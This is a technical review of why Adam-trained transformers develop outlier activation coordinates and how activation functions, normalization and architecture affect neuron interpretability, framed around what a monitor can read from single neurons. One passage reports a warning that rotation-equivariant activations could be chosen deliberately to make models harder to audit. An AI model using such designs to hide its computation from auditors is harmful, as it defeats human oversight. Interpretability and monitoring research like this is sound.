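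Replacing Adam with SGD plus momentum removed the outliers from a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories. The excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100 by the end of training with Adam, but stayed at about 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, but since both models did reach it, the difference can't be due to one having learned less.

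Kaul and colleagues compared more optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Their own optimizer, OrthoAdam, runs Adam in randomly rotated axes. The table includes perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
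| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

RMSProp gives each weight its own step size, as Adam does, but doesn't average past gradients. It produced about half as much kurtosis as Adam, so separate step sizes are enough to cause outliers. Averaging past gradients seems to make them worse.

The SGD models trained eight times as long as the others. SGD without momentum still predicted text much worse than Adam, so that comparison alone can't rule out that outliers simply appear once a model gets good enough. SGD with momentum had lower perplexity than Adam and a kurtosis of only 5, which counts against that explanation. He and colleagues ran a similar check on a small image classifier, for which SGD and Adam converge at similar speeds, and SGD again produced fewer outliers.

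Kaul and colleagues also found that the largest weights were those that act on the outlier coordinates, for example by writing to them from an attention or MLP layer. For those weights to grow so large, the optimizer must have given them bigger updates than the other weights.

### Running Adam in rotated axes

Adam and SGD differ in more than their dependence on the axes, since SGD has no adaptive step sizes at all. OrthoAdam isolates the axes by keeping Adam's calculation and changing only where it takes place. Before training, it draws a random orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) for each set of weights. Q then stays fixed, and each training step works as follows:

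1. Compute the gradient g as usual.
2. Rotate it to get Qg.
3. Update Adam's running averages from Qg and compute Adam's step s from them.
4. Rotate the step back to get Qᵀs.
5. Change the weights by Qᵀs times the learning rate.

For the gradient (3, 4), Adam's first step is (1, 1). If Q is a 30-degree rotation, the rotated gradient is (0.60, 4.96). Adam's first step in those axes is also (1, 1), and rotating it back gives (1.37, 0.37). This step is as long as Adam's usual one, but its direction depends on randomly chosen axes unrelated to the residual coordinates.

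With OrthoAdam, kurtosis fell from 140 to 3.0 and perplexity barely changed. Outliers therefore appear when Adam adapts its step sizes along the axes in which the network stores its weights, not whenever step sizes are adaptive. The small effect on perplexity is a little surprising, since Maes and colleagues saw a slowdown in rotated axes, but they rotated all the weights together, whereas OrthoAdam rotates each set separately.

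OrthoAdam didn't achieve this result alone. All five models in the table also had single-scale normalization and a modified softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. The standard softmax gives token i the weight exp(xᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(xⱼ). These weights add up to 1, so an attention head that finds nothing relevant still has to attend to something. In models like GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which makes the first token the only one visible to all the others. Heads with nothing to do tend to put their attention there. Kaul and colleagues add 1 to the denominator:

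softmax-1(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) ÷ (1 + Σ exp(xⱼ))

When two tokens both score −5, the standard softmax gives each a weight of 0.5, while softmax-1 gives each about 0.007, which lets the head output almost nothing.

To separate the effects of the two changes, Kaul and colleagues trained 130-million-parameter models with neither, one or both. All the models had single-scale normalization. The table shows average kurtosis on the first token and on all later tokens.

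| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, later tokens | Llama 2 design, first token | Llama 2 design, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Softmax-1 only | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam only | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 mostly reduced kurtosis on the first token, and OrthoAdam mostly reduced it on the rest. This supports the view of Kaul and colleagues that first-token attention and the persistent outliers are separate phenomena. The Llama 2 results are harder to reconcile with that view, because OrthoAdam had no effect by itself, yet combined with softmax-1 it reduced kurtosis on later tokens from 181.2 to 6.9. The optimizer and the attention function evidently interact in that architecture, and we can't say how much of the kurtosis each one causes.

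The learned normalization scales also matter. In shorter GPT-2 runs with softmax-1, OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 3.0 with one scale for all coordinates, but 188.4 with LayerNorm and 380.9 with an RMSNorm that has a scale for each coordinate. With that RMSNorm, OrthoAdam did worse than Adam, which gave a kurtosis of 230.4. This fits the symmetry argument, in which separate scales make training depend on the residual axes with any optimizer.

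With all three changes, the method also worked on a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. Kurtosis fell to about 3 on the first token and on later tokens, and perplexity was slightly lower than in the conventional model.

### Normalization as a second cause

He and colleagues kept AdamW and changed the architecture instead. They first removed the learned scales from the normalization layers of a 130-million-parameter transformer, which produced higher kurtosis than any other normalization they tried. Elhage and colleagues had also seen slightly heavier tails with a single scale, but in the runs by Kaul and colleagues, switching to a single scale cut Adam's kurtosis by about 40%. The effect of the scales under Adam therefore varies by setup, but in all three studies the outliers remained without them.

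He and colleagues then removed the normalization layers. This normally makes training unstable, so they multiplied each layer's contribution to the residual stream by a number below 1. They also normalized the queries and keys inside the attention layers, which stops attention from collapsing onto single tokens. They call the result the Outlier Protected block.

The new block learned as well as the standard one. At 1.2 billion parameters, both reached a perplexity of 13.9. He and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion parameters on 6 billion tokens, again with AdamW. The standard model's kurtosis, averaged over layers, rose above 600, while the Outlier Protected model's stayed below 10. (The minimum on their scale is 1.) Adam alone is therefore not enough to produce extreme outliers.

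The normalization layers aren't enough either. He et al. kept them and made the optimizer less dependent on individual weights by raising Adam's constant ε, which moves Adam closer to SGD with momentum. They also tried SOAP, an optimizer that computes a rotation from the statistics of each matrix's gradients, runs AdamW in the rotated axes and rotates the step back. SOAP resembles OrthoAdam, but SOAP's rotation is learned and changes during training.

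The table shows average kurtosis for models with 125 million parameters after training on about 12 billion tokens. Each of the first four rows keeps the changes from the rows above it. The last row returns ε to its default and replaces AdamW with SOAP. Gated attention is an earlier design that keeps the normalization layers but lets an attention head switch itself off.

| Training setup | Standard block | Gated attention | Outlier Protected block |
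|---|---|---|---|
| Default AdamW | 25.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 28.8 | 7.1 |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| ε raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| SOAP | 5.1 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

SOAP reduced kurtosis in the standard block by more than 90% compared with AdamW at the same learning rate and ε, and the model also predicted text better. But in the gated design, SOAP did no better than a larger ε, so the effect of changing the optimizer's axes depends on the architecture. In the 7-billion-parameter model, raising ε brought peak kurtosis below 10 but slowed training considerably.

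Ordinary training settings also affected kurtosis. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, kept it down, and a higher learning rate usually raised it. He and colleagues expressed the change in kurtosis from a single training step as a sum of terms in powers of the learning rate. Most of the growth came from terms beyond the first power, which helps explain why lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers in another experiment.

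They conclude that the extreme outliers in language models come from an interaction between the normalization layers and an optimizer that adapts each weight separately. Part of the mechanism follows from an identity. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of d residual coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

n²d × kurtosis + sum of squared off-diagonal entries of XᵀX = sum of squared entries of XXᵀ

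The right-hand side measures how similar the model's activation vectors are across inputs. It equals n²d² if all n inputs produce the same vector, but only nd² if the vectors are perpendicular and equally long. When the vectors are similar, some term on the left must be large, and it may be the kurtosis. In a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the highest kurtosis, over 1,000 at its peak, also had the most similar vectors, with an average correlation between inputs above 0.8. Kurtosis and correlation rose and fell together during training.

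The identity doesn't explain why the outliers lie on axes, since a rotation leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Kurtosis is 1 if every input produces the vector (1, 1, …, 1) and d if every input produces (√d, 0, …, 0). The inputs are equally similar in both cases, so some other factor must determine which case occurs. He and colleagues found that the link between similarity and kurtosis depended on whether the optimizer adapts each weight separately, which suggests that this factor is the optimizer.

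### Muon

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole and has no preferred axes, so it should remove outliers without the drawbacks of SGD. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Setup | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
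| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
| The same, plus embedding projections | 703 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, plus single-scale normalization | 67 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, plus both additions | 0.04 |

Switching to Muon while still training the embeddings with Adam, as is usual, reduced excess kurtosis by only 13%. The remaining sources, as expected from the symmetry argument, are the parameters left to Adam and the separate normalization scales. Removing only one of these sources was never enough. Park and colleagues suggest that once outliers form anywhere in the network, they spread through the rest.

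Using Muon for the embeddings would have slowed training by a further 6%, so Park and colleagues kept Adam for them and instead added two learned matrices called embedding projections, one after the embedding table and one before the output layer. Adam still works along the axes of the embedding table, but the projection mixes those axes before they reach the residual stream. After training, developers can multiply the projections into the neighboring matrices.

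The full recipe had almost no effect on performance. The average score on ten benchmarks was 41.4, compared with 41.5 for Adam, and perplexity was slightly better. Park and colleagues then trained the same design on a trillion tokens, and the outliers never appeared. This is the best evidence that a language model of useful size can work without outliers, though the team didn't test larger models.

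The trillion-token model used the standard softmax, and many of its attention heads still concentrated on the first tokens. Heavy attention to the first token therefore neither requires outliers nor always produces them. In the models trained with Adam, heads ignored the other tokens by giving them strongly negative scores, using a few very large coordinates. In the Muon model, the scores were more balanced and drew on many coordinates. Both methods work because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

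In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) compared six optimizers on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately and measured outliers with the max-to-median ratio. A higher learning rate raised the ratio under every optimizer, and Muon consistently had the lowest ratio.

Shampoo had the highest ratio, which the symmetry argument would not predict. Shampoo multiplies each gradient matrix by matrices computed from the statistics of its rows and columns. These matrices rotate with the gradient, so Shampoo shouldn't prefer any axes. He and colleagues had also found that working in Shampoo's rotated axes reduced outliers. The two groups measured different parts of the network, which may explain part of the disagreement. He and colleagues measured the residual stream across layers and seldom saw extreme outliers near the end of the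 network, where Vlassis and colleagues measured. Learned normalization scales could also create outliers under Shampoo. No experiment has yet settled the question.

A low ratio also did not predict which models would stay accurate after quantization. Vlassis and colleagues took models with equal loss and rounded their weights and activations to 4 bits. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on three benchmarks after rounding was 63.9% for Shampoo, 62.5% for AdamW and 47.8% for Muon.

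These experiments all trained models from scratch. For fine-tuning, *Advancing Model Refinement* first reported that Muon made models more robust to 4-bit rounding than Adam did on six of eight benchmarks, but a correction notice has since withdrawn the finding. The training software had silently replaced both optimizers with AdamW, so the paper had compared AdamW with itself. The notice adds that repeated quantizations of the same model can differ by several points, enough to be mistaken for an effect of the optimizer.

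### Whether outliers serve a purpose

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* treats outliers as a side effect of training choices, and *S2D* (2026) calls their extreme size a preventable artifact of AdamW. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2026) argues instead that the network uses outliers to control the size of its other values.

Suppose 999 of 1,000 residual coordinates have a typical size of 1, and the last one equals 100. The root mean square of the vector is about 3.3, so RMSNorm divides every coordinate by 3.3. If the last coordinate were also about 1, RMSNorm would leave the others nearly unchanged. The network can therefore scale all the other coordinates up or down by adjusting this one. The outlier is still about 30 after the division, but a learned scale of 0.006 can reduce it to about 0.18.

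This pattern appeared in a trained model with 24.6 billion parameters, where coordinate 304 was large on every token and its learned scale fell as low as 0.004, while most other scales stayed near 1. Qiu and colleagues also found coordinates that were large on nearly all tokens in several released models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.

They tested the idea by interfering with outliers in models with 2 billion parameters. When they capped residual values at 100, training failed. With a cap of 1,000, training finished, but the loss rose from 1.964 to 1.970. Replacing the normalization layers with a function that treats each coordinate separately shrank the largest activation from about 6,000 to 73 but raised the loss by 0.259.

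To give the network another way to rescale its activations, they also added a small learned gate after each normalization layer in a model that already had gated attention. The optimizer stayed the same, but the largest activation fell from about 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951. This suggests that outliers are not purely a by-product of Adam.

These results show that a network trained in the usual way relies on its outliers, but the model that Park and colleagues trained has none and performs just as well. The Outlier Protected block, which has no normalization layers, also matched the standard block, so the large loss that Qiu and colleagues saw after removing those layers may be due to their particular replacement. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why rescaling helps training.

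Their account also does not explain why the outliers lie on axes. RMSNorm divides by a number that depends only on the vector's length, so a large component in any fixed direction would shrink the other components just as well. The rotated models of Elhage and colleagues had a kurtosis of 3 in the residual stream and worked normally. Most plausibly, both sides are partly right: the architecture makes a large component that is similar for all inputs useful to the network, and Adam, along with separate normalization scales, places that component on one or a few axes.

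### Which models use Muon

Developers have adopted Muon because it trains models more efficiently. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), models with 1.2 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.895 with Muon and 2.943 with AdamW. The gap was slightly larger after eight times as much training. But *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) concludes that the ranking of optimizers depends on model size, batch size and tuning, and that no optimizer replaces AdamW in every setting.

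Moonlight was an early large model trained with Muon. It has 16 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. According to *MuonAll* (2025), its developers trained it on 5.7 trillion tokens. Developers now use Muon to train several leading Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) lists the optimizers of recent open-weight models. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their optimizers, so it is unclear how widely they use Muon.

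Whether residual coordinates become outliers depends on which parameters a developer leaves to AdamW. DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon with the usual exceptions, leaving parameters such as the embedding table and the normalization scales to AdamW. This is close to the setup in which Park and colleagues still measured an excess kurtosis of 1,575. The architectures differ, so the figure doesn't carry over, but there is no good reason to assume that DeepSeek-V4 is free of outlier coordinates. Kimi K3's technical report lists no exceptions to Muon among its weight matrices. If Muon also trains the embeddings, that would remove one source of outliers. An overseer can check for outliers by running the released weights and measuring the kurtosis of the activations.

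### From residual coordinates to neurons

The evidence that Adam helps cause outlier coordinates is strong for small and medium models. Direct comparisons with SGD cover models of up to 130 million parameters, and those with OrthoAdam and Muon cover models of up to about 1.5 billion. At 7 billion, He and colleagues varied the architecture and ε but kept AdamW. For the largest models, the evidence is that they have outliers of the same kind, which is weaker than evidence from training them without Adam.

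All these experiments measured large values in the residual stream, and none tested whether people could understand individual MLP neurons. The results don't apply to neurons, because the activation function privileges the neuron axes under any optimizer. A model trained with SGD or Muon could have a residual stream with no preferred axes and still have neurons that each respond to one thing.

The optimizer could also affect neurons in a way that would not show up in the residual stream's kurtosis. Adam adapts the weights into and out of each neuron separately, which might make features line up with neurons more often, or less. Muon gives equal weight to all the directions in which a matrix's gradient points, which might spread features over more neurons. Both effects are speculative, but researchers could test them by training matched models with Adam and Muon to the same loss, then scoring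 their neurons and random directions as *Network Dissection* did for an image classifier.

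## Training experiments on the activation function and architecture

To test whether features follow the axes on which the activation function acts, researchers have to move or remove those axes and retrain the network. They can also keep the axes and change other parts of the design to see whether people can understand more of the neurons.

### Moving the axes

The cleanest test is Bird's, in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*. It uses tanh, an activation function that squashes any number to between −1 and 1. Ordinary tanh acts on each coordinate separately. Bird's version measures how far the activation vector x extends along each of a chosen set of unit vectors bᵢ, applies tanh to those lengths and adds up the results:

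σ(x) = Σ tanh(x · bᵢ) bᵢ

If the bᵢ are the standard axes, this is ordinary tanh, which maps (2, 0) to (0.96, 0). If they are the standard axes rotated by 45 degrees, the function maps (2, 0) to (1.26, 0), and the diagonal vector (1.41, 1.41) now shrinks to length 0.96. The special directions have rotated, but the computer still stores the numbers along the standard axes.

Bird trained small autoencoders on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small color photographs (CIFAR). An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from it. Bird used SGD with momentum, drew the starting weights from a Gaussian and left out normalization, so nothing else in the setup had strongly preferred axes. Bird also avoided classification tasks, because a classifier's output layer gives each human label its own axis, which might influence the layers before it.

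In the main experiments, the activation function acts only after the layer that Bird measured, so it can't directly push the measured activations toward its axes. If they line up with those axes, it is because training adjusted the earlier weights to suit the function.

The measurement works as follows:

1. Take two of the function's special directions, which together define a plane.
2. Sweep a cone, the "spotlight", through a full turn in that plane.
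3. At each angle, record the share of activation vectors that fall inside the cone.
4. Repeat for every pair of special directions and average the results.

With the usual setting, a vector counts as inside the cone if it lies within about 26 degrees of the cone's center. In 24 dimensions, fewer than one in a billion random directions meet this condition, so even a small share of activations inside the cone suggests clustering. If activations cluster along the special directions, this share rises and falls regularly as the cone rotates.

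In a network with a 24-number layer, the share was very low before training. After training, it peaked whenever the spotlight pointed along one of the activation function's axes. In a network with a 10-number layer, Bird also swept the spotlight along the standard axes and along random ones. Neither sweep gave a regular signal, though the standard axes produced one small peak that may be a coincidence. These results are strong evidence that activations follow the activation function's axes, and that the standard axes matter only because activation functions normally act along them.

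The alignment varied between planes. The peaks contained around 90% of the images in some planes and close to none in many others, so the network seems to have used only some of the available axes.

Activations also sometimes clustered between the special directions. Bird tried activation functions with one more special direction than the layer has dimensions, spread evenly like the corners of a tetrahedron in three-dimensional space. Activations in the small networks then clustered as far as possible from the special directions, while those in the larger networks clustered along them. Even with ordinary perpendicular axes, one of the larger networks had a few clusters between axes. Bird suggests that using the directions between axes gives the network room for more features. Ten axes offer 20 directions, counting both signs, but 1,024 diagonals, although features on diagonals interfere with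 each other more. A monitor could read a feature on an axis from one unit, but would need all ten units to read a feature on a diagonal.

Bird also checked whether individual axes were interpretable. In a network trained on photographs, one axis had strongly negative values for ships and airplanes and positive values for frogs, horses and deer. Bird reads it as separating woodland scenes from sky and water. Several other axes in the same network behaved almost identically. But Bird picked these examples by hand and interpreted them by visual inspection, and some axes showed no such differences between classes. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that representations align with the axes than that individual axes are interpretable.

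### Removing the axes

A function with no special directions provides a further test. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a version that applies tanh to the length of the whole vector and keeps its direction:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) × x/‖x‖

The two functions agree for vectors on an axis and differ elsewhere. Ordinary tanh maps (3, 4) to (0.995, 0.999), which is almost on the diagonal. The new version maps it to (0.60, 0.80), which points in the same direction as (3, 4). The new version is rotation-equivariant because it scales each vector by a factor that depends only on the vector's length.

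Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on the same photographs, again measuring an 18-number layer that comes before any activation function. For each plane spanned by two axes, Bird projected the nearby activations onto the plane, then overlaid all the planes in one picture. With ordinary tanh, the activations collapsed during training into narrow beams, mostly along the axes or the diagonals, and the number of points close enough to a plane to appear in the picture rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000. With the rotation-equivariant version, the number stayed near 2,000 and the activations formed a smooth cloud.

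In deeper networks, the rotation-equivariant version also produced some clusters, but they did not line up with the axes. Bird thinks they reflect real groupings in the data. With ordinary tanh, several beams that began at other angles drifted onto the axes during training. Leaky-ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, differed from its own rotation-equivariant version in a similar way, so the beams are unlikely to come from a peculiarity of tanh such as its upper limit.

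Some pictures from the rotation-equivariant networks showed faint bright spots on the axes. Bird attributes them to the method, which counts chance variation along each axis repeatedly because each axis belongs to many of the overlaid planes. The spots still appeared when Bird measured the same networks along rotated axes, which supports this explanation.

Bird also proposes that superposition of distinct features may itself result from functions with preferred axes, but the experiments are too small to establish that. Preliminary results link the beams to worse image reconstruction, so the alignment that an overseer would like may reduce performance.

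*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) shows how to simplify a network whose activation functions have no preferred axes. We can write any weight matrix as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are rotations (possibly with reflections) and Λ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. In an ordinary network, the activation functions on either side prevent R and Qᵀ from merging into the neighboring weight matrices. A rotation-equivariant function commutes with rotations, so R can merge into the next weight matrix and Qᵀ into the previous one. Only Λ remains, connecting each neuron to a single neuron in the next layer. Doing this at every other layer of a deep, wide network removes nearly half its parameters without changing what it computes.

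Such activation functions would also have a drawback for oversight, because they would let a developer rotate the hidden neurons as freely as the residual stream. Bird (2025) warns that people could choose them deliberately to make models harder to audit.

### Rotating a trained layer

Older experiments rotate a layer of an already trained network. MIT CSAIL's Network Dissection project found that units were less interpretable after a rotation. It rotated only the recorded activations, so the network itself worked as before. The test looked only at positive activations. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* removes this limit by treating positive and negative activations alike.

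Rotating a layer's output inside the network tests whether the network depends on the axes. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, trained an image classifier with SGD to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the first layer's output by a random rotation before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then did the same to each later layer in turn. Without activation functions, the next layer could learn the inverse rotation and undo the change completely.

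The retrained layers could not undo the rotations. Accuracy fell significantly, and it fell further as the rotations reached deeper layers. Rotating and freezing a single layer also lowered accuracy considerably. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when Brown and colleagues replaced the rotated layers with untrained layers of random weights, so rotating the trained layers destroyed most of the benefit of training them.

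This experiment, like the earlier one by Godfrey and colleagues, shows that a network depends on the axes it was trained with. Neither experiment tests whether people can understand the neurons on those axes.

### Whether separate networks share their neurons

Even if a network depends on its particular axes, it might have learned equally well with different neurons on them. Brown and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks from different random initializations. In each layer, they matched every neuron in one network to a neuron in the other, making the matched activations as similar as possible, and then measured the correlation between them. Two networks with the same neurons in a different order would have a correlation of 1.

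The scores stayed well below 1 and hardly changed as network width increased up to 32-fold. For all but the narrowest networks, scores were lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones, so training had made the neurons differ more from run to run.

Earlier studies had suggested that the neurons of two wide networks match, because averaging the networks' weights after reordering the neurons lost little accuracy. Brown and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that wide networks tolerate noise in their weights. When they averaged a trained network with a random one, the damage also shrank as the networks got wider. Successful averaging is therefore weak evidence that the neurons match.

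These results are consistent with the theorem of Yamins and Nayebi, which guarantees a match only for the fraction of neurons that the task needs. CIFAR-10 may need only a small fraction of the neurons in a very wide layer. The results do show, however, that the guarantee may be of little use in practice.

Separately trained networks were much more similar when they shared their first layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them and trained the rest of the second network from a new random start. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the correlation between the networks substantially, both in ConvNeXt, a fairly recent image classifier design, and in image transformers. In ConvNeXt, they could also attach the later layers of one network to the early layers of the other, with no conversion in between, and lose less accuracy than without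 the shared blocks. This is probably because residual connections carry the early layers' output forward, so the later layers learn in the same coordinates.

A monitor that reads a particular neuron is therefore specific to one training run. If a developer retrains the model from a new random initialization, neuron 2,760 will probably respond to something else, and the layer may have no neuron that responds to what neuron 2,760 did before.

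### SoLU

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic designed an activation function to make neurons more readable. SoLU multiplies each number by its share in a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

SoLU penalizes features that spread over several neurons. For example, it maps (4, 0) to about (3.93, 0), which is nearly as long. It maps (2.83, 2.83), a diagonal vector of about the same length as (4, 0), to (1.41, 1.41), which is half as long.

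The researchers compared SoLU with GELU in language models of five sizes, the largest with 50 billion parameters. For each size, they drew 60 neurons from each version. The raters, who were also researchers on the study, looked at about 20 text passages that strongly activated a neuron and tried to find an explanation quickly. They did not know which model the neuron came from. The share of neurons with a quick explanation was 35% with GELU and 60% with SoLU.

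By itself, SoLU made the models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers fixed this by adding a normalization layer after the activation function, but that may have let the models spread some features across several neurons again. When no neuron responds strongly, normalization can enlarge the small activations that SoLU has reduced, and later layers can use features spread across them. The researchers suspected that SoLU made some features easier to interpret and others harder. Someone who inspected only the neurons might explain most of them and still miss features that the model relies on.

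### Retraining InceptionV1

The largest reported improvement is in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that early researchers who studied neurons used as their main example. Cammarata, one of those researchers and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls finding almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable, with the same model size and training data. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

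Designers introduced the improvements to help deep layers learn better. Cammarata's explanation is that flaws in the old architecture made the later layers overflow. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, gives ConvNeXt as an example of the modern architectures with more than 99% readable neurons in the last layer. Since these architectures combine several improvements, that figure doesn't show which of them made the difference.

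As a control, Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, and its deep layers were still messy. Retraining with present-day software is therefore not enough to clean them up. This matters because InceptionV1 is older than some techniques that are now routine. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* points out that the network predates the adoption of batch normalization and Adam, and suggests that some of its early neurons are messy because gradients did not reach the early layers well.

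Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small model might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forces networks to combine unrelated features, the smallest versions should have been much harder to read.

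The tools for studying neurons changed along with the architecture. Researchers used to generate an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible and describe it. According to 高, these images tended to include cat whiskers and dog fur because the training set contains so many animals, which made neurons look like animal detectors when they weren't. Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure to stay closer to how real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it. These tools made far more of the neurons in the original InceptionV1 explainable too, so some of the rise from almost none to 99% must come from better pictures rather than the architecture.

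The verdicts are also harder to compare than those on SoLU, whose raters judged both versions at the same time without knowing which was which. Here Cammarata reports both verdicts, which were reached years apart, and "easily interpretable" is a subjective standard. Without a baseline of random directions, we can't tell from the percentage whether the neuron axes are special. The last layer of a classifier is also close to the human labels, an influence that Bird avoided by using autoencoders, so the result may not hold for layers further from the labels.

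Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend heavily on how it is described, as the best-known neuron in InceptionV1 shows. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years it was the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata now says that it detects a V shape. According to 高, pointed fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. These new examples make the V-shape description more convincing than a label invented to cover cats and cars. But a monitor still can't use a high activation of this neuron to determine whether a picture contains a cat or a car.

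The same problem affects Cammarata's general account, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. 高 gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow or round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to green broccoli. Each step makes sense, so a researcher who traced them would call the neuron understandable, but its value alone doesn't distinguish flowers from broccoli.

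Readable neurons may also leave out part of what a layer represents. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of the original network, where researchers had identified neurons that detect curves at various angles. The autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the set, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. This is evidence that some useful features didn't align with individual neurons, even in the network's most readable layers. It doesn't show whether the improved architecture would have the same gaps.

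Other researchers disagree about how much the essay changes. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes several of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. This matters for single-neuron monitors, because a dangerous behavior could show up only in a combination of neurons even if every neuron in the layer had a clear description.

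### Gated layers

Tigges and colleagues find that the neurons of gated MLPs are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they activate. They studied models that were already trained, so their result can't show whether gating made the neurons more readable. To test this, researchers could train matched models with and without gates and have raters judge how readable the neurons are without knowing which model each came from, as the SoLU team did.

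GELU and SoLU privilege the same axes, yet raters could quickly explain far more neurons in the SoLU models. The gap was even larger between the old and improved versions of InceptionV1, although the neurons in both lie on the axes of an activation function. An overseer can tell from a model's architecture which axes to examine, but how much they can learn from the neurons on those axes depends on the rest of the design, and they have to measure it in each model.

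## Weight decay and sparsity penalties

Plain weight decay has no preferred axes, but in a network with ReLU neurons it works like a penalty on the number of active neurons, which can make features line up with neurons.

### How a sum of squares becomes a sparsity penalty

Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, explain the effect with a network that has one hidden layer. Neuron k reads the input through its incoming weights wₖ and writes its value along its outgoing weights vₖ:

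f(x) = Σ vₖ ReLU(wₖ · x − bₖ)

Weight decay corresponds to adding a multiple of ½ Σ (‖wₖ‖² + ‖vₖ‖²) to the loss. For any numbers a and b, (a − b)² is at least 0, so ½(a² + b²) is at least ab, with equality when a = b. Therefore

½ Σ (‖wₖ‖² + ‖vₖ‖²) ≥ Σ ‖wₖ‖ ‖vₖ‖

In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Rescaling in this way can always make the incoming and outgoing weights equal in length without changing the network's function. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights have length 4 and its outgoing weights have length 1. Its penalty, half the sum of the squared lengths, is ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. Rescaling both to length 2 reduces the penalty to 4, the product of the lengths. A network that minimizes the penalized loss must therefore have incoming and outgoing weights of equal length at every neuron, and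 its penalty is the sum of these products over all neurons.

We can also rescale each neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1. The sum of products is then the sum of the lengths of the outgoing weights, a penalty statisticians call the group lasso. Because the lengths aren't squared, this penalty removes whole neurons. Deleting a neuron whose outgoing weights have length 0.01 would lower a squared penalty by only 0.0001, but it lowers this one by 0.01. According to Parhi and Nowak, an early version of this result appeared in 1998 but was little known until researchers rediscovered it in 2015.

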